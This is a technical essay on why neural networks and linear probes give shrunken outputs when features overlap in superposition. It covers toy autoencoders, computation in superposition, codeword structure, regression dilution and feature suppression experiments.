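The loss is lowest when c equals the feature's average over all inputs. The feature is active one-sixth of the time and averages 1/2 when active, so this average is 1/12. Replacing zero with 1/12 lowers the loss by 1/144, or about 0.0069. This takes the pentagon's loss from 0.06874 to 0.06180, the value Chen and colleagues report for a pentagon whose sixth bias is positive.

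The reduction of 1/144 is the square of the feature's average. Replacing any feature with its average instead of zero reduces the error by the square of that average, because moving the constant away from the average adds the square of the distance to the error.

The figure of 1/12 depends on every input having one active feature. In the data that Elhage and colleagues used, an input may have no active features, and a feature's average is p/2. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) considers a network that represents only as many features as it has dimensions. The features that the network represents need no bias, while the best biases for the others are generally nonzero and depend on how often each feature is active.

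Using a feature's average value as the default output, instead of zero, helps less as the feature becomes rarer. Always outputting zero gives an average squared error of p/3. Outputting the average reduces this by p²/4, or 3p/4 of that error. The reduction is 75 percent for a feature that is always active, 12.5 percent when p = 1/6, and less than 4 percent when p = 0.05.

Training can also fail to learn the default. If an unrepresented feature starts with a negative bias, its output is zero on every input. A small change to the bias then has no effect on the loss, so gradient-based training has no direct signal to make the bias positive. Chen and colleagues treat the pentagon with a zero default as a place where training can stall, although they observed a transition from it to the pentagon with a default of 1/12.

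### When several features are active

The exact calculation excludes inputs with two or more active features. For five features with p = 0.05, *Alternative Models of Superposition* estimates that about 20 percent of inputs have one active feature and about 2 percent have more, so the calculation omits roughly one in ten nonempty inputs.

The errors can be large when two features are active at once. In the trained pentagon, two neighboring features that are both active at 1 reinforce each other, and each comes out at 1.51. If the two are not neighbors, their directions are 144 degrees apart and nearly cancel. Both outputs are then zero, while the inactive feature between them comes out at 0.56.

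Co-activation can raise or lower an output, but in the pentagon it lowers outputs on average. Suppose two features are active, each with a random value between 0 and 1. Either feature's output averages 0.62 if the two are neighbors and 0.14 if they are not. The two cases are equally likely, so the overall average is 0.38, compared with 0.43 for a feature active alone. The true values average 0.50. These figures assume the weights stay fixed at their best values for single-feature inputs. Training on frequent co-activation would change the weights too.

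General results also tend to be most precise for very sparse data. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction loss for a family of activation functions, and these bounds are tight when features are very sparse.

A different kind of shrinkage can appear when features are dense. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features in one dimension, without biases. When features were often active and both were important, the best weights could both be about 1/√2. Each output is then half the sum of the two features. If both features are always active, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a feature with true value v produces an average output of v/2 + 0.25, which is halfway between v and the feature's average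 of 0.5.

In this arrangement, the second feature supplies the constant that a bias would otherwise provide. The total squared error is 1/12, compared with 1/3 if the network represents one feature and outputs zero for the other. With a bias, the network could also reach 1/12 by representing one feature perfectly and outputting 0.5 for the other. McGrath's solution therefore has a lower error than ignoring a feature only because the network has no biases.

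### Features that are not equal

Importance influences which features receive a default value. Elhage and colleagues found that a network with two dimensions and five features of varying importance represented only the two most important features, separately, when the data was dense. With sparser data, it represented more features in overlapping directions. In a larger example with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features began to share dimensions first, and the most important ones only as sparsity increased further.

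A feature's importance does not change its best default value. Importance multiplies the error of that feature's output by the same factor on every input, so the constant that minimizes the error is still the feature's average. For a represented feature, importance can affect the best length of its direction, because lengthening the direction to improve the feature's own output also increases its leaks into other outputs, which may have different importances.

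Features also differ in how often they are active. Elhage and colleagues started from a pentagon with p = 0.05 and changed the frequency of one feature. The other directions moved away from that feature's direction when it became more common and closer when it became rarer. Once it was rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of opposite directions, and the rare feature lost its direction. In the single-feature case, this collapse would remove the threshold from the other four features and leave the fifth with a constant output.

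*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports a similar division in networks with 1,000 features of unequal frequency. The lengths of the features' directions cluster near 0 and 1, and more frequent features tend to have longer directions. The strength of weight decay affects the fraction of features the network represents. A single average response slope for such a network would combine features that respond fairly strongly with features that hardly respond.

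### Separate weights for storing and reading

The autoencoder uses the same directions to store and read features, so the leak from feature 1 into output 2 has the same weight as the leak from feature 2 into output 1. This restriction matters little in a regular pentagon, because all features are alike. If the storage and readout weights are separate, multiplying the storage directions by some factor and dividing the readout directions by it leaves every output unchanged, so a direction's length alone is not enough to determine the gain.

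*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) uses a variant with a trainable matrix between the encoder and the decoder. It keeps the bias and the ReLU, which still removes negative interference. The extra matrix, however, can change the gain without changing the length of a stored direction.

Separate weights also let a network reduce interference in one feature's output while allowing more in another's. Elhage and colleagues found this in a network trained to compute absolute values. In their simplified example, a neuron receives one feature with weight 2 and another with weight −1/2, then contributes to the corresponding outputs with weights 1/2 and 2. Each feature reaches its own output at the correct strength, but the first can leak into the second output at four times its value, while the second leaks into the first at only a quarter of its value. When the first feature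 would cause the large positive leak, another neuron pushes the second output below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to zero.

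## Shrunken outputs in networks that compute more functions than they have neurons

Computing an absolute value takes two ReLU neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. In the absolute-value network that Elhage and colleagues trained, features shared neurons rather than each having two of their own, as Shi and colleagues describe. Researchers call this computation in superposition, meaning that a network applies more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. An autoencoder only has to return what it stored, but here interference arises in the neurons that do the computing.

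The most detailed measurements of shrinkage in such networks come from a simpler task. A network with 50 ReLU neurons receives 100 inputs and should return the ReLU of each one. One neuron can do this perfectly for one input. If each neuron handles only one input, the network gets 50 outputs right and has no neurons left for the other 50.

### An apparent success

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced this task in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* to test a method that splits a network's weights into parts, ideally one for each function the network computes. Their network assigns each input a fixed random direction of length 1 in a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions. The 50 neurons read from the stream and add their results to it, and the network reads each output along the direction of the matching input. The target for each input x is x + ReLU(x). The stream already contains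 x, so the neurons only need to add ReLU(x).

The inputs are sparse, with active values spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the loss is squared error. Dividing the loss by p makes losses comparable across sparsities. An ignored function then has a loss of 1/6, because an active input is positive half the time and its square averages 1/3. A network that computes 50 functions perfectly and ignores the other 50 has an average loss of 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all 100 features alike.

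That looked like computation in superposition, but Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution might depend less on sparsity than superposition should. They called it "compressed computation" to distinguish the two.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the low loss to an accident in the task. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions are not exactly perpendicular, and their overlap is typically about 0.03. Reading input 1 from the stream therefore returns x₁ plus small amounts of the other 99 inputs, while the target contains only x₁. To match the target, the neurons have to supply

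ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a matrix that cancels the unwanted mixing. If W_E is the matrix of random directions, M equals I − W_EᵀW_E. Its diagonal is zero because every direction has length 1.

The mixing term is small for any one pair of inputs, but each output receives mixing from 99 other inputs. The total has a mean square of about 99 × 0.001 × 1/3, or 0.033 in the same units as the loss. A network that computes 50 functions and does not correct for the mixing would therefore have a loss of about 0.117 rather than 0.083. Bhagat and colleagues kept 0.083 as a reference line, although they note that it is exact only without mixing.

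They then replaced the original network with a single layer of 50 neurons and put M directly into the labels, which let them vary it. A random M reproduced the original pattern of losses. Without M, the network did not beat the naive loss on sparse inputs. The loss fell as they increased the standard deviation of M's entries to about 0.03, then rose as they increased it further.

When a network trained with mixing was then trained further on clean labels, its loss went straight back to the naive level. This suggests that mixing does more than help training find a good solution that would then work without it.

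The mixing makes some leakage useful. A leak from input 2 into output 1 is normally an error, but here the label for output 1 also contains a little of input 2. Training can find weights whose leaks partly match M. In the trained network, the combined input and output weights correlated strongly with the entries of M, and the neurons' directions lay mostly in the 50-dimensional subspace where M is positive. Bhagat and colleagues also built weights from M alone, without training. These weights also beat the naive loss, but by less than the trained weights did, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained.

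### A uniform 70 percent

In the network trained on sparse inputs, several neurons contributed to each feature, and their contributions added up to about 70 percent of the correct response, with a similar shortfall for every feature. Scaling by a constant produces the same pattern, but the network achieved its low loss by fitting the mixing term. A uniformly weak response is therefore not enough to show that a network computes in superposition.

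The residual stream also makes the shortfall look smaller, because it passes x through at full strength. For a positive input, the neurons supply only 70 percent of the x they should add, so the whole network returns about 1.7x instead of 2x, or 85 percent of the correct output.

Braun and colleagues reported a different kind of shrinkage, in the weight components that their method extracted. They tested the method on two autoencoders like those of Elhage and colleagues, one with five features in two dimensions and one with 40 features in ten. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were only 89 and 94 percent as long as the weights they should have matched. They suspect a trade-off between accuracy and a penalty on complex components, perhaps made worse by interference. In the 50-neuron network, they attribute much of the shrinkage to a setting that sometimes forced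 the method to use more components than there were active features, which spread one function over several components. Because the shrinkage comes partly from the method, measuring a network's gain from the components would underestimate it.

### A default value without a bias

Bhagat and colleagues found another solution with denser inputs, from about p = 0.2 upward. Half the features had one neuron each and came out at nearly full strength, while the other half barely responded.

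These networks still beat the naive loss on dense inputs. An autoencoder with biases can do this by outputting the average value of each feature it ignores, but these networks have no biases. Bhagat and colleagues proposed that they instead build a default from the features they do compute, with small positive weights from all the neurons to the ignored outputs. The sum of many active neurons varies relatively little between inputs, so it can stand in for a constant. A hand-coded network of this kind matched or beat the trained ones on clean labels.

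Let S be the sum of the 50 computed outputs and w the weight on S in every ignored output. The best w reduces the squared error of an ignored output by the square of that output's average, multiplied by the fraction (average of S)²/(average of S²). With a real bias, the fraction would be 1.

| Probability p | Fraction | Error removed with S | Error removed with a real bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.2% | 0.75% |
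| 0.2 | 0.80 | 6% | 7.5% |
| 1 | 0.97 | 36% | 37.5% |

When inputs are sparse, S is usually close to zero or much larger than its average, so treating it as a constant works poorly. The default would hardly help anyway.

Researchers can easily miss a default built from other features if they test one feature at a time. When they activate one ignored feature and leave the others at zero, S is zero and so is the output. On ordinary dense inputs, that output is close to the ignored feature's average, but it varies with the other features instead of the ignored one.

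### Training on the fourth power of the error

In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection, so the target is exactly ReLU(x) and mixing cannot help. Their network has 100 inputs, 50 ReLU neurons without biases, and 100 linear outputs. Each input is active with probability 0.02, again with values spread evenly between −1 and 1. On average, two inputs are active and one of them is positive.

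The network trained on squared error computed half of the 100 functions almost perfectly and ignored the rest, while the one trained on the fourth power of the error computed all of them about equally well. The naive solution has about 28 times the fourth-power loss of the second network. Giving its ignored outputs a default value lowers that loss by only about 7 percent.

One measure of how evenly a network treats its features is the standard deviation of the features' errors divided by their average error. This ratio is 1 if half the features have no error and the other half have equal errors. The ratio was 0.999 for squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8.

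The ignored features are an extreme case of shrinkage, because their response slope is zero. Across all 100 features, the average slope under squared error is about 0.5. With linear readouts, sharing dimensions would give the same average slope and the same loss. In this task, negative inputs cause extra errors when features share neurons, which would favor ignoring half of the features.

The input weights can carry information about a feature to the neurons even when the network ignores that feature and outputs zero for it. In their own squared-error networks with 100 or more neurons, Borobia and colleagues calculated that a linear rule with a threshold could detect every feature from the neurons' inputs, before the ReLU, when only one feature was active. With two active features, the rule was no longer guaranteed to detect the worst feature.

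Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe trained examples of computation in superposition as very recent. Earlier attempts include the absolute-value network and *Compressed Computation*, in which Newgas (2025) trained a network with a limited number of neurons to compute the logical AND of every pair of sparse inputs.

### Codewords of five to seven neurons

Each input feature has large positive weights (averaging 0.34) to between five and seven neurons and small negative weights (averaging −0.02) to the rest. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the set of neurons with large weights the feature's codeword. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. By these figures, two features share an average of about 0.5 neurons, so most pairs share one neuron or none.

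When one feature is active at a positive value, its codeword neurons switch on. The other neurons receive slightly negative inputs, which their ReLUs set to zero. The output weights, or decoder, then map the codeword to a peak at the correct output and smaller, unwanted values at the outputs of features that share neurons with the active one.

The researchers used a swap test to check that the codeword identifies the feature. They placed the activations that one feature produced in its codeword neurons on the codeword of another feature with the same number of neurons. In every case, the second feature then had the largest output. The set of active neurons therefore identifies the feature, though the test doesn't show whether the output has the right size.

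The decoder closely resembles a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, with a cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 would mean that they differ only in scale. A pseudoinverse is the matrix that comes closest to undoing another matrix when no exact inverse exists.

This allowed a description of the network that, given the codewords, needs only three numbers: one for all weights inside the codewords, one for all weights outside them, and a scale for the decoder. The table shows how well this description and several variations perform.

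| Input weights | Decoder | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Trained codewords, two values | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.13 |
| Trained codewords, every weight fitted | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.05 |
| Trained codewords, two values | Trained freely | 1.06 |
| Trained input weights | Scaled pseudoinverse, swapped in afterward | 1.15 |
| Trained together with the decoder | Scaled pseudoinverse throughout | 1.05 |
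| Designed codewords of 5 neurons, small overlaps | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.12 |
| Random codewords of 5 neurons | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.90 |

Designed codewords do as well as the trained ones, so the exact choice of neurons hardly matters. The overlap between codewords matters much more. Random codewords have almost twice the trained network's loss, but only 1.36 times its loss after an optimization step reduces their overlaps.

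The remaining 13 percent is only partly understood. Weights inside the codewords vary. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, which accounts for about two-thirds of this variation. But the best weights vary about as much in designed codes where every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords.

### Why the slope isn't the decoder's scale

When one feature is active at a time, the network's response to positive inputs is a straight line with the slope of about 0.81 mentioned earlier. The line is straight because the network has no biases, so multiplying all its inputs by a positive number multiplies every output by the same number. The network can therefore scale its response to a single active feature but cannot set a threshold. A network with biases could respond to the same interference differently.

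A pseudoinverse decoder already shrinks its outputs. The input weights form a matrix with 50 rows and 100 columns. Borobia and colleagues prove that if a linear network applied that matrix and then its pseudoinverse, the features' own gains would add up to 50, and so average 0.5. The figure of 0.81 therefore does not mean that the decoder is a pseudoinverse scaled down by 19 percent.

The ReLU changes this figure only slightly, by removing the small negative activations. With the published average weights and an idealized code in which every feature uses the same number of neurons, the unscaled pseudoinverse returns an active feature at about 0.48 of its value. The decoder would have to multiply the pseudoinverse by about 1.7 to reach 0.81, and by about 2.1 to return the full value. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim don't print the scale they fitted, so 1.7 is an estimate. It suggests that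 the network scales up the pseudoinverse, but not by enough to restore the full signal.

Results from Borobia and colleagues support the same conclusion. They compared trained readouts with unscaled pseudoinverses in networks of 50, 100 and 200 neurons trained on fourth-power error. After rescaling to full gain, the trained readouts had only about 2 to 3 percent more cross-talk than the pseudoinverses, which achieve the minimum. Before rescaling, however, the pseudoinverses had 6.6 to 9.7 times the loss of the trained readouts. The two kinds of readout differ little in how they separate features, so much of the difference in loss probably comes from the pseudoinverse's low gain.

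### Does leakage explain the shortfall?

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim attribute the slope of 0.81 to leakage through shared neurons into the outputs of inactive features. They infer this from the network's structure and do not test it separately, but the published weights allow a rough check of whether the leakage is large enough to explain the slope.

Suppose that no two codewords share more than one neuron. Each feature then shares one neuron with about 54 others and none with the remaining 45. In the idealized code, at full gain, a feature active at 1 leaks about 0.12 into each of the 54 outputs and about −0.08 into each of the 45. The fourth powers of these leaks add up to about 0.013. The table gives the resulting fourth-power error for several gains.

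| Gain | Error in the active output | Error from leaks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.0084 | 0.0085 |
| 0.81 | 0.0013 | 0.0055 | 0.0068 |
| 0.7 | 0.0081 | 0.0031 | 0.0112 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0008 | 0.0633 |

The total is lowest at a gain of 0.81, which matches the measured slope, and shrinking the outputs this much nearly halves the loss. Leakage is therefore large enough to explain the shortfall. The exact match is partly luck, though. If a few pairs share two neurons, the best gain falls to about 0.78, because fourth powers give large leaks much more weight.

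The calculation also assumes that features are active one at a time, which is seldom true here. When one of 100 features is active and p is 0.02, all the others are inactive only about 14 percent of the time. If leaks from several positive features add up, the best gain falls to about 0.75. With this change, the estimated loss of the naive solution is roughly 30 times that of the shared one, close to the reported 28. The estimate therefore seems to describe the interference fairly well, although its predicted gain is somewhat low.

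Negative inputs cause another error, which does not appear when features are tested one at a time. A negative input should produce an output of zero, but it pushes its codeword neurons down, so a positive feature that shares one of those neurons loses part of its signal. At the average overlap, this lowers the output of a feature at strength 1 by roughly another 5 percent on ordinary inputs. The slope of 0.81 describes the response to isolated features, so the average response to training inputs may be weaker.

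A stronger check would compare slopes across loss exponents. With the same leaks and one active feature at a time, the best gain should rise from about 0.75 for an exponent of 3 to 0.81 for an exponent of 4 and 0.86 for 8. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained networks with all three exponents but report the slope only for 4. They also trained a larger network, with 1,000 features and 500 neurons. They report that its errors were evenly spread but don't report how strongly it responded. No published result shows how the slope depends on width, sparsity or the loss.

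### Reporting presence instead of strength

Similar codes need not lead to shrunken outputs if the task doesn't require the network to output strengths. Gibson (2026), in *Neural networks learn bloom filters*, trained a small ReLU network to identify which few tokens from a large vocabulary were present in its input. The tokens present had random positive strengths, but the target distribution gave each of them the same probability and all other tokens zero. The loss measured the mismatch between this distribution and the network's own.

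The network learned a binary code in which each token has large weights to its own small set of positions. Gibson compares it to a Bloom filter, a data structure that records each item in a collection by switching on several positions. An item counts as present if all its positions are on. Recorded items therefore always count as present, but an absent item can too if other items have switched on all its positions.

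In Gibson's network, positions that belong to active tokens start with a wide range of values, because tokens differ in strength and some positions belong to more than one active token. The hidden layer then subtracts most of the excess, leaving these positions at nearly the same level. In a hand-built version of the network, a negative bias sets the point where subtraction begins. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network has neither that bias nor a residual connection to subtract from.

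A plot of an active token's output against its strength would be nearly flat. In a network that should return the ReLU of its input, a flat line means complete shrinkage, but here it is the correct result. The response slope measures error only if the network's task is to return the feature's value.

Interference causes a different kind of error in this network. Usually the active tokens receive almost all the probability in nearly equal shares. Occasionally they cover every position of an absent token, which then receives about as much probability as each of them. Absent tokens with all but one position covered may also receive a small share. Since probabilities add up to 1, every false positive lowers the probabilities of the active tokens. With five active tokens and one false positive, for example, each active token's probability falls from 0.20 to about 0.17.

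Gibson only partly explains how the trained weights produce such even probabilities, and does not claim that large language models use the same method. A network trained to give the active tokens unequal probabilities learned an identical hidden layer, which suggests that a network can identify the active features in one step and set their strengths in another.

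## What a linear probe reports when features overlap

The readouts discussed so far were part of the networks themselves, but researchers also add their own. A linear probe is a linear predictor that a researcher trains to estimate a feature from a network's activations, using inputs with known values of the feature. When features overlap, the probe can give a weak reading of a feature that is fully active, so a weak reading is not enough to conclude that the feature is weak or missing.

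### Two features on one line

The smallest example is the earlier case from Shi and colleagues, in which two independent features share one dimension as h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The best linear readout has a gain of 0.5.

With only one activation to read, a probe is a constant plus a slope times h. The slope that minimizes squared error is the covariance of f₁ and h (a measure of how far they vary together) divided by the variance of h. Since f₂ is independent of f₁, the covariance is simply the variance of f₁, p(1 − p). Both features contribute to the variance of h, which is 2p(1 − p). The slope is therefore 1/2. Because h averages zero, the constant is the average of f₁, which is p:

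estimate of f₁ = p + h/2

The table shows the readings for p = 0.02.

| f₁ | f₂ | h | Share of inputs | Linear probe for f₁ | ReLU readout for f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 96.04% | 0.02 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.96% | 0.52 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 1.96% | −0.48 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.04% | 0.02 | 0 |

A fully active feature gives a reading of about 0.5, and making the features rarer only brings the reading closer to that value. A steeper slope would improve the reading when f₁ is active alone but push it further below zero when f₂ is active alone. These two cases are equally common at any p. A ReLU readout avoids the trade-off and fails on only one input in 2,500.

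*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* uses the term "non-linear superposition" for features like these, which a nonlinear decoder can recover to a chosen accuracy but a linear decoder cannot. As Shi and colleagues point out, a feature may therefore be present even when a linear probe scores low.

The probe is still a good detector. Any threshold between 0.02 and 0.52 catches f₁ whenever f₂ is off and never gives a false alarm. The usual threshold of 0.5 barely works here and would fail with more crowding. In the pentagon of five features in a plane, the best gain is 0.4, so a feature active alone at full strength reads 0.42, which is below the threshold, and the probe misses it.

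### New combinations of features

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility. Linear representation means that the activations are a weighted sum of feature directions, as assumed so far, while linear accessibility means that a linear function of the activations can recover the features. When there are more features than dimensions, features can be linearly represented without being linearly accessible.

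A probe can also fit its training data perfectly but fail on combinations of features absent from that data. For example, take the triangle of three directions in a plane, and suppose every training input has two features active at strength 1, either features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3. Many linear probes for feature 1 fit these inputs exactly, returning 1 for the first pair and 0 for the second. The one with the smallest weights returns 0.5 when features 1 and 3 are active together, even though feature 1 is still at strength 1. The three pairs produce different hidden vectors, so a nonlinear decoder could tell them apart.

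In theory, the gap between linear and nonlinear recovery can be large. For a million features with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions and a linear one about 20,000. The typical hidden size of a language model, which they give as 4,096, lies between the two. These figures are rough because the calculation sets unknown constant factors to 1. Shi and colleagues add that the linear bound concerns the worst error over every allowed combination of features, so average error on ordinary inputs may behave differently. The proof also assumes that the number of active features is at most on the order of the logarithm of the total number of features, which is about 14 here, compared with the 100 active features in the example.

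Barin-Pacela and colleagues found some evidence of a gap in a real model, the small language model Pythia-70M. The method they used, which searches for a sparse combination of learned directions separately for each input, outperformed probes on the raw activations.

### Regression dilution

The factor of one half in the two-feature probe is an instance of regression dilution, or attenuation bias, which Charles Spearman described in 1904. Noise in the input variable of a regression flattens the fitted slope. Suppose that y = βx, but the researcher measures x with an independent error that averages zero. Let S be the variance of the true x and N the variance of the error. The covariance of the measured x with y is βS, because the error is unrelated to y. The variance of the measured x is S + N. The fitted slope is therefore, on average,

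β × S/(S + N)

Error in the input variable stretches the data horizontally but not vertically, so the best-fitting line is flatter. Its slope shrinks to a fraction of the true slope, equal to the signal variance divided by the signal variance plus the noise variance.

We can apply this to the probe by treating h as a noisy measurement of f₁, with −f₂ as the noise. Signal and noise both have variance p(1 − p), so the attenuation factor is 1/2. More generally, for uncorrelated features of equal variance read along their own directions, the noise-to-signal ratio N/S equals R, the sum of squared overlaps. The attenuation factor is then 1/(1 + R), which is also the best gain for a linear readout.

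Ting (2024), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, uses this result to explain why models that infer a star's properties from its spectrum tend to underestimate high values and overestimate low ones. Astronomers often attribute this bias to inaccurate labels or a shortage of extreme examples, but it remained when Ting simulated data with perfect labels and evenly spread values. The predictions had a response slope of 0.99 when the standard deviation of the true inputs was ten times that of the noise, and 0.5 when the two were equal. More training data reduced the uncertainty in the slope but did not bring it closer to 1.

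Extra inputs reduce shrinkage only if they carry overlapping information. If each input contributes an independent part of the answer, every part shrinks, and so does the total. But if all the inputs reflect the same underlying quantity, their errors partly cancel. For example, in simulated spectra with a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, increasing the number of wavelengths from 10 to 100 raised the response slope for a star's metal content from 0.63 to 0.85.

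Variation in a second property of the stars, temperature, can undo this benefit. With 100 wavelengths and a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, the slope was 0.998 when every star had the same temperature, but it fell to 0.81 when temperatures varied by up to 2,000 degrees in either direction. Temperature and metal content affect many of the same wavelengths, so less of the variation in the spectrum is specific to metal content. This resembles interference between features, although the spectra also contain measurement noise.

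### The same curve in neural networks

Most of that analysis concerns linear regression. Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, repeated the basic experiment with a neural network that had two hidden layers of 64 units. The network learned y = 2x from 1,000 examples with noisy values of x. Its response slope was about 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 when the signal-to-noise ratio was 0.3, 1 and 3, close to what S/(S + N) predicts. The signal-to-noise ratio here compares standard deviations, so S/N in the formula is its square.

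The network's thousands of parameters therefore did not prevent the attenuation. But the true relationship was a straight line, and Ting notes that the network effectively learned a linear function. Curved relationships have no equally simple formula, though Ting's approximation for powers of x implies stronger attenuation. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, it implies a loss of about 4 percent for a square and 8 percent for a cube, compared with 1 percent for a straight line.

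Ting's remedy, LatentNN, extends a method for straight lines known as Deming regression. It gives every training example an adjustable input z, which starts at the measured value x. Training changes the network f and all the values of z together to minimize

Σ (y − f(z))²/σ_y² + Σ (x − z)²/σ_x²

where σ_y and σ_x are the sizes of the errors in the labels and inputs. The first sum rewards accurate predictions from the adjusted inputs, and the second keeps those inputs close to the measurements. The network can then fit the relationship between y and its estimates of the true inputs. Ting also penalizes large network weights, which prevents the network from fitting peculiarities of the adjusted values.

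With one input, LatentNN raised the response slope from about 0.5 to about 1, even when noise and signal were equally large. With three correlated inputs at the same noise level, it reached only 0.7, compared with 0.2 for an ordinary network. Ting considers it reliable when the signal-to-noise ratio is about 2 or more. The noise levels must be known in advance. Underestimating the input noise leaves some of the attenuation, and overestimating it can make the slope too steep.

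Ting judged the correction by the response slope rather than by the size of the errors. On new data, the corrected network's inputs are still noisy, and the network no longer damps that noise. For linear readouts, the mean squared error is given by (1 − g)² + g²R, with R = 1 when noise and signal have equal variance. In that case, a slope of g = 1 gives twice the error of a slope of g = 0.5.

### Where interference differs from noise

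The comparison with measurement noise works well for independent features in a crowded space. It correctly implies that a larger training set will not remove the shrinkage, and that the slope depends on the variances in the training data. If a researcher fits the two-feature probe to data in which f₁ is active half the time and f₂ still has a probability of 0.02, the signal variance rises from 0.0196 to 0.25 while the noise variance stays at 0.0196. The slope therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.93. When f₁ is active alone, the reading is now 0.98 instead of 0.52, although the network and its activation are the same. Researchers who balance their data like this will see much less shrinkage than those who sample ordinary text.

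In Ting's setting, label errors do not flatten the slope, because they are independent of the true value. Errors in yes-or-no labels always depend on the true value, because they can only lower a true 1 or raise a true 0. If a fraction e of these labels are flipped at random, the slope is multiplied by a further 1 − 2e, so mislabeling 5 percent of them reduces the slope by another 10 percent.

Interference also has structure that measurement noise lacks, so a probe can sometimes cancel it completely. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Their overlap is 0.8, but a probe with weights (1, −4/3) has a gain of 1 for the first feature and no response to the second. No choice of weights could cancel independent noise in both activations. Overlap therefore dilutes a linear probe only when too many features vary for the probe to cancel them all. If the activations are also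 noisy, the weights that cancel the second feature multiply the noise by 5/3.

The dilution formula also assumes that noise is independent of the signal, which is not true when features are correlated. If the two opposed features have equal variance and a correlation of r, the best probe still has a slope of 1/2 in h, but its response slope is (1 − r)/2. At r = 0.5, the response slope is 0.25, because features that tend to occur together cancel more often. For features that point the same way, a positive correlation raises the response slope.

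Finally, interference depends on which other features are active, whereas a measuring instrument's noise may be much the same from one data set to the next. A probe trained on texts where f₂ never occurs has no interference in its training data and learns a slope of 1. On a text where only f₂ is active, its reading for f₁ is then about −1. To correct a probe with a method like LatentNN, a researcher would therefore first need to estimate the interference in the particular data set, including how it is correlated across activations.

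### Shrinkage from a penalty on weights

Researchers often fit probes with ridge regression, whose penalty on large coefficients shrinks the slope further. Ting's formula for several noisy inputs has the same form as the ridge solution. With n training examples and noise variance N in each input, the noise acts like a ridge penalty of strength nN. More data reduces the shrinkage from a fixed ridge penalty but not the shrinkage from noise, because the noise's equivalent penalty grows with n.

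For the two-feature probe, a ridge penalty of strength λ, added to the sum of squared errors, gives a slope of approximately

S/(S + N + λ/n)

The table uses p = 0.02 and λ = 1. The last column shows what would happen if f₁ had the dimension to itself.

| Training examples | Slope with interference | Slope without interference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

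With 100 examples, the penalty alone reduces the slope by a third, because even a modest penalty is large relative to a rare feature's small variance. With 10,000 examples, nearly all the remaining shrinkage comes from interference. Refitting a probe with more data or a weaker penalty can separate the effects of the penalty and interference.

Ting varied the strength of a similar penalty in the neural network and found no change in the response slope. This supports the view that noise, not the penalty, caused the attenuation in that network. The slope can stay unchanged only over a limited range of penalty strengths, since a strong enough penalty would flatten any network's output.

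Many probes instead use logistic regression, which outputs the probability that a feature is present. If a linear boundary separates the training examples perfectly, the fit keeps improving as the weights grow, so they grow until a penalty or early stopping limits them. The size of the raw score then depends on how the researcher fitted the probe, so it can't be used to measure the feature's strength.

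### Magnitude and ranking

A probe's readings can be much too small and still separate inputs that contain a feature from inputs that don't. AUROC, a common measure of this separation, is the probability that a randomly chosen input with the feature gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen input without it, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. At p = 0.02, the two-feature probe explains only half the variance of f₁ but has an AUROC of 0.99.

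Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this difference in autoencoders with 16 features and four hidden dimensions. Each feature was present with probability 0.1 and, when present, had a strength between 0.2 and 1. Two of the features, A and B, had opposite directions. They first trained the networks to reproduce their inputs, then added a penalty on the output for B to test whether a network that no longer outputs a feature still represents it.

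The loss averages the squared errors of the 16 outputs and adds the square of B's output, y. If B's true value is t, the terms that involve y are

(y − t)²/16 + y²

and they are smallest at y = t/17. With the encoder held fixed, the penalty therefore calls for an ordinary readout scaled down by a factor of 17. Scaling leaves the order of the outputs unchanged, so the AUROC should not change at all.

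Training did not reach this solution. It pushed the sum entering B's ReLU below zero on almost every input, which made the output zero. The same problem can stop an autoencoder from learning a default value. The table gives averages over 30 networks with fixed encoders. The error is the mean squared error of B's output on inputs that contain B.

| Output for B | AUROC | Error when B is present |
|---|---|---|
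| Before suppression | 0.853 | 0.141 |
| Scaled by 1/17 | 0.853 | 0.374 |
| After training with the penalty | 0.504 | 0.398 |
| Original bias restored | 0.820 | 0.221 |
| Original weights restored | 0.557 | 0.376 |
| Both restored | 0.853 | 0.141 |

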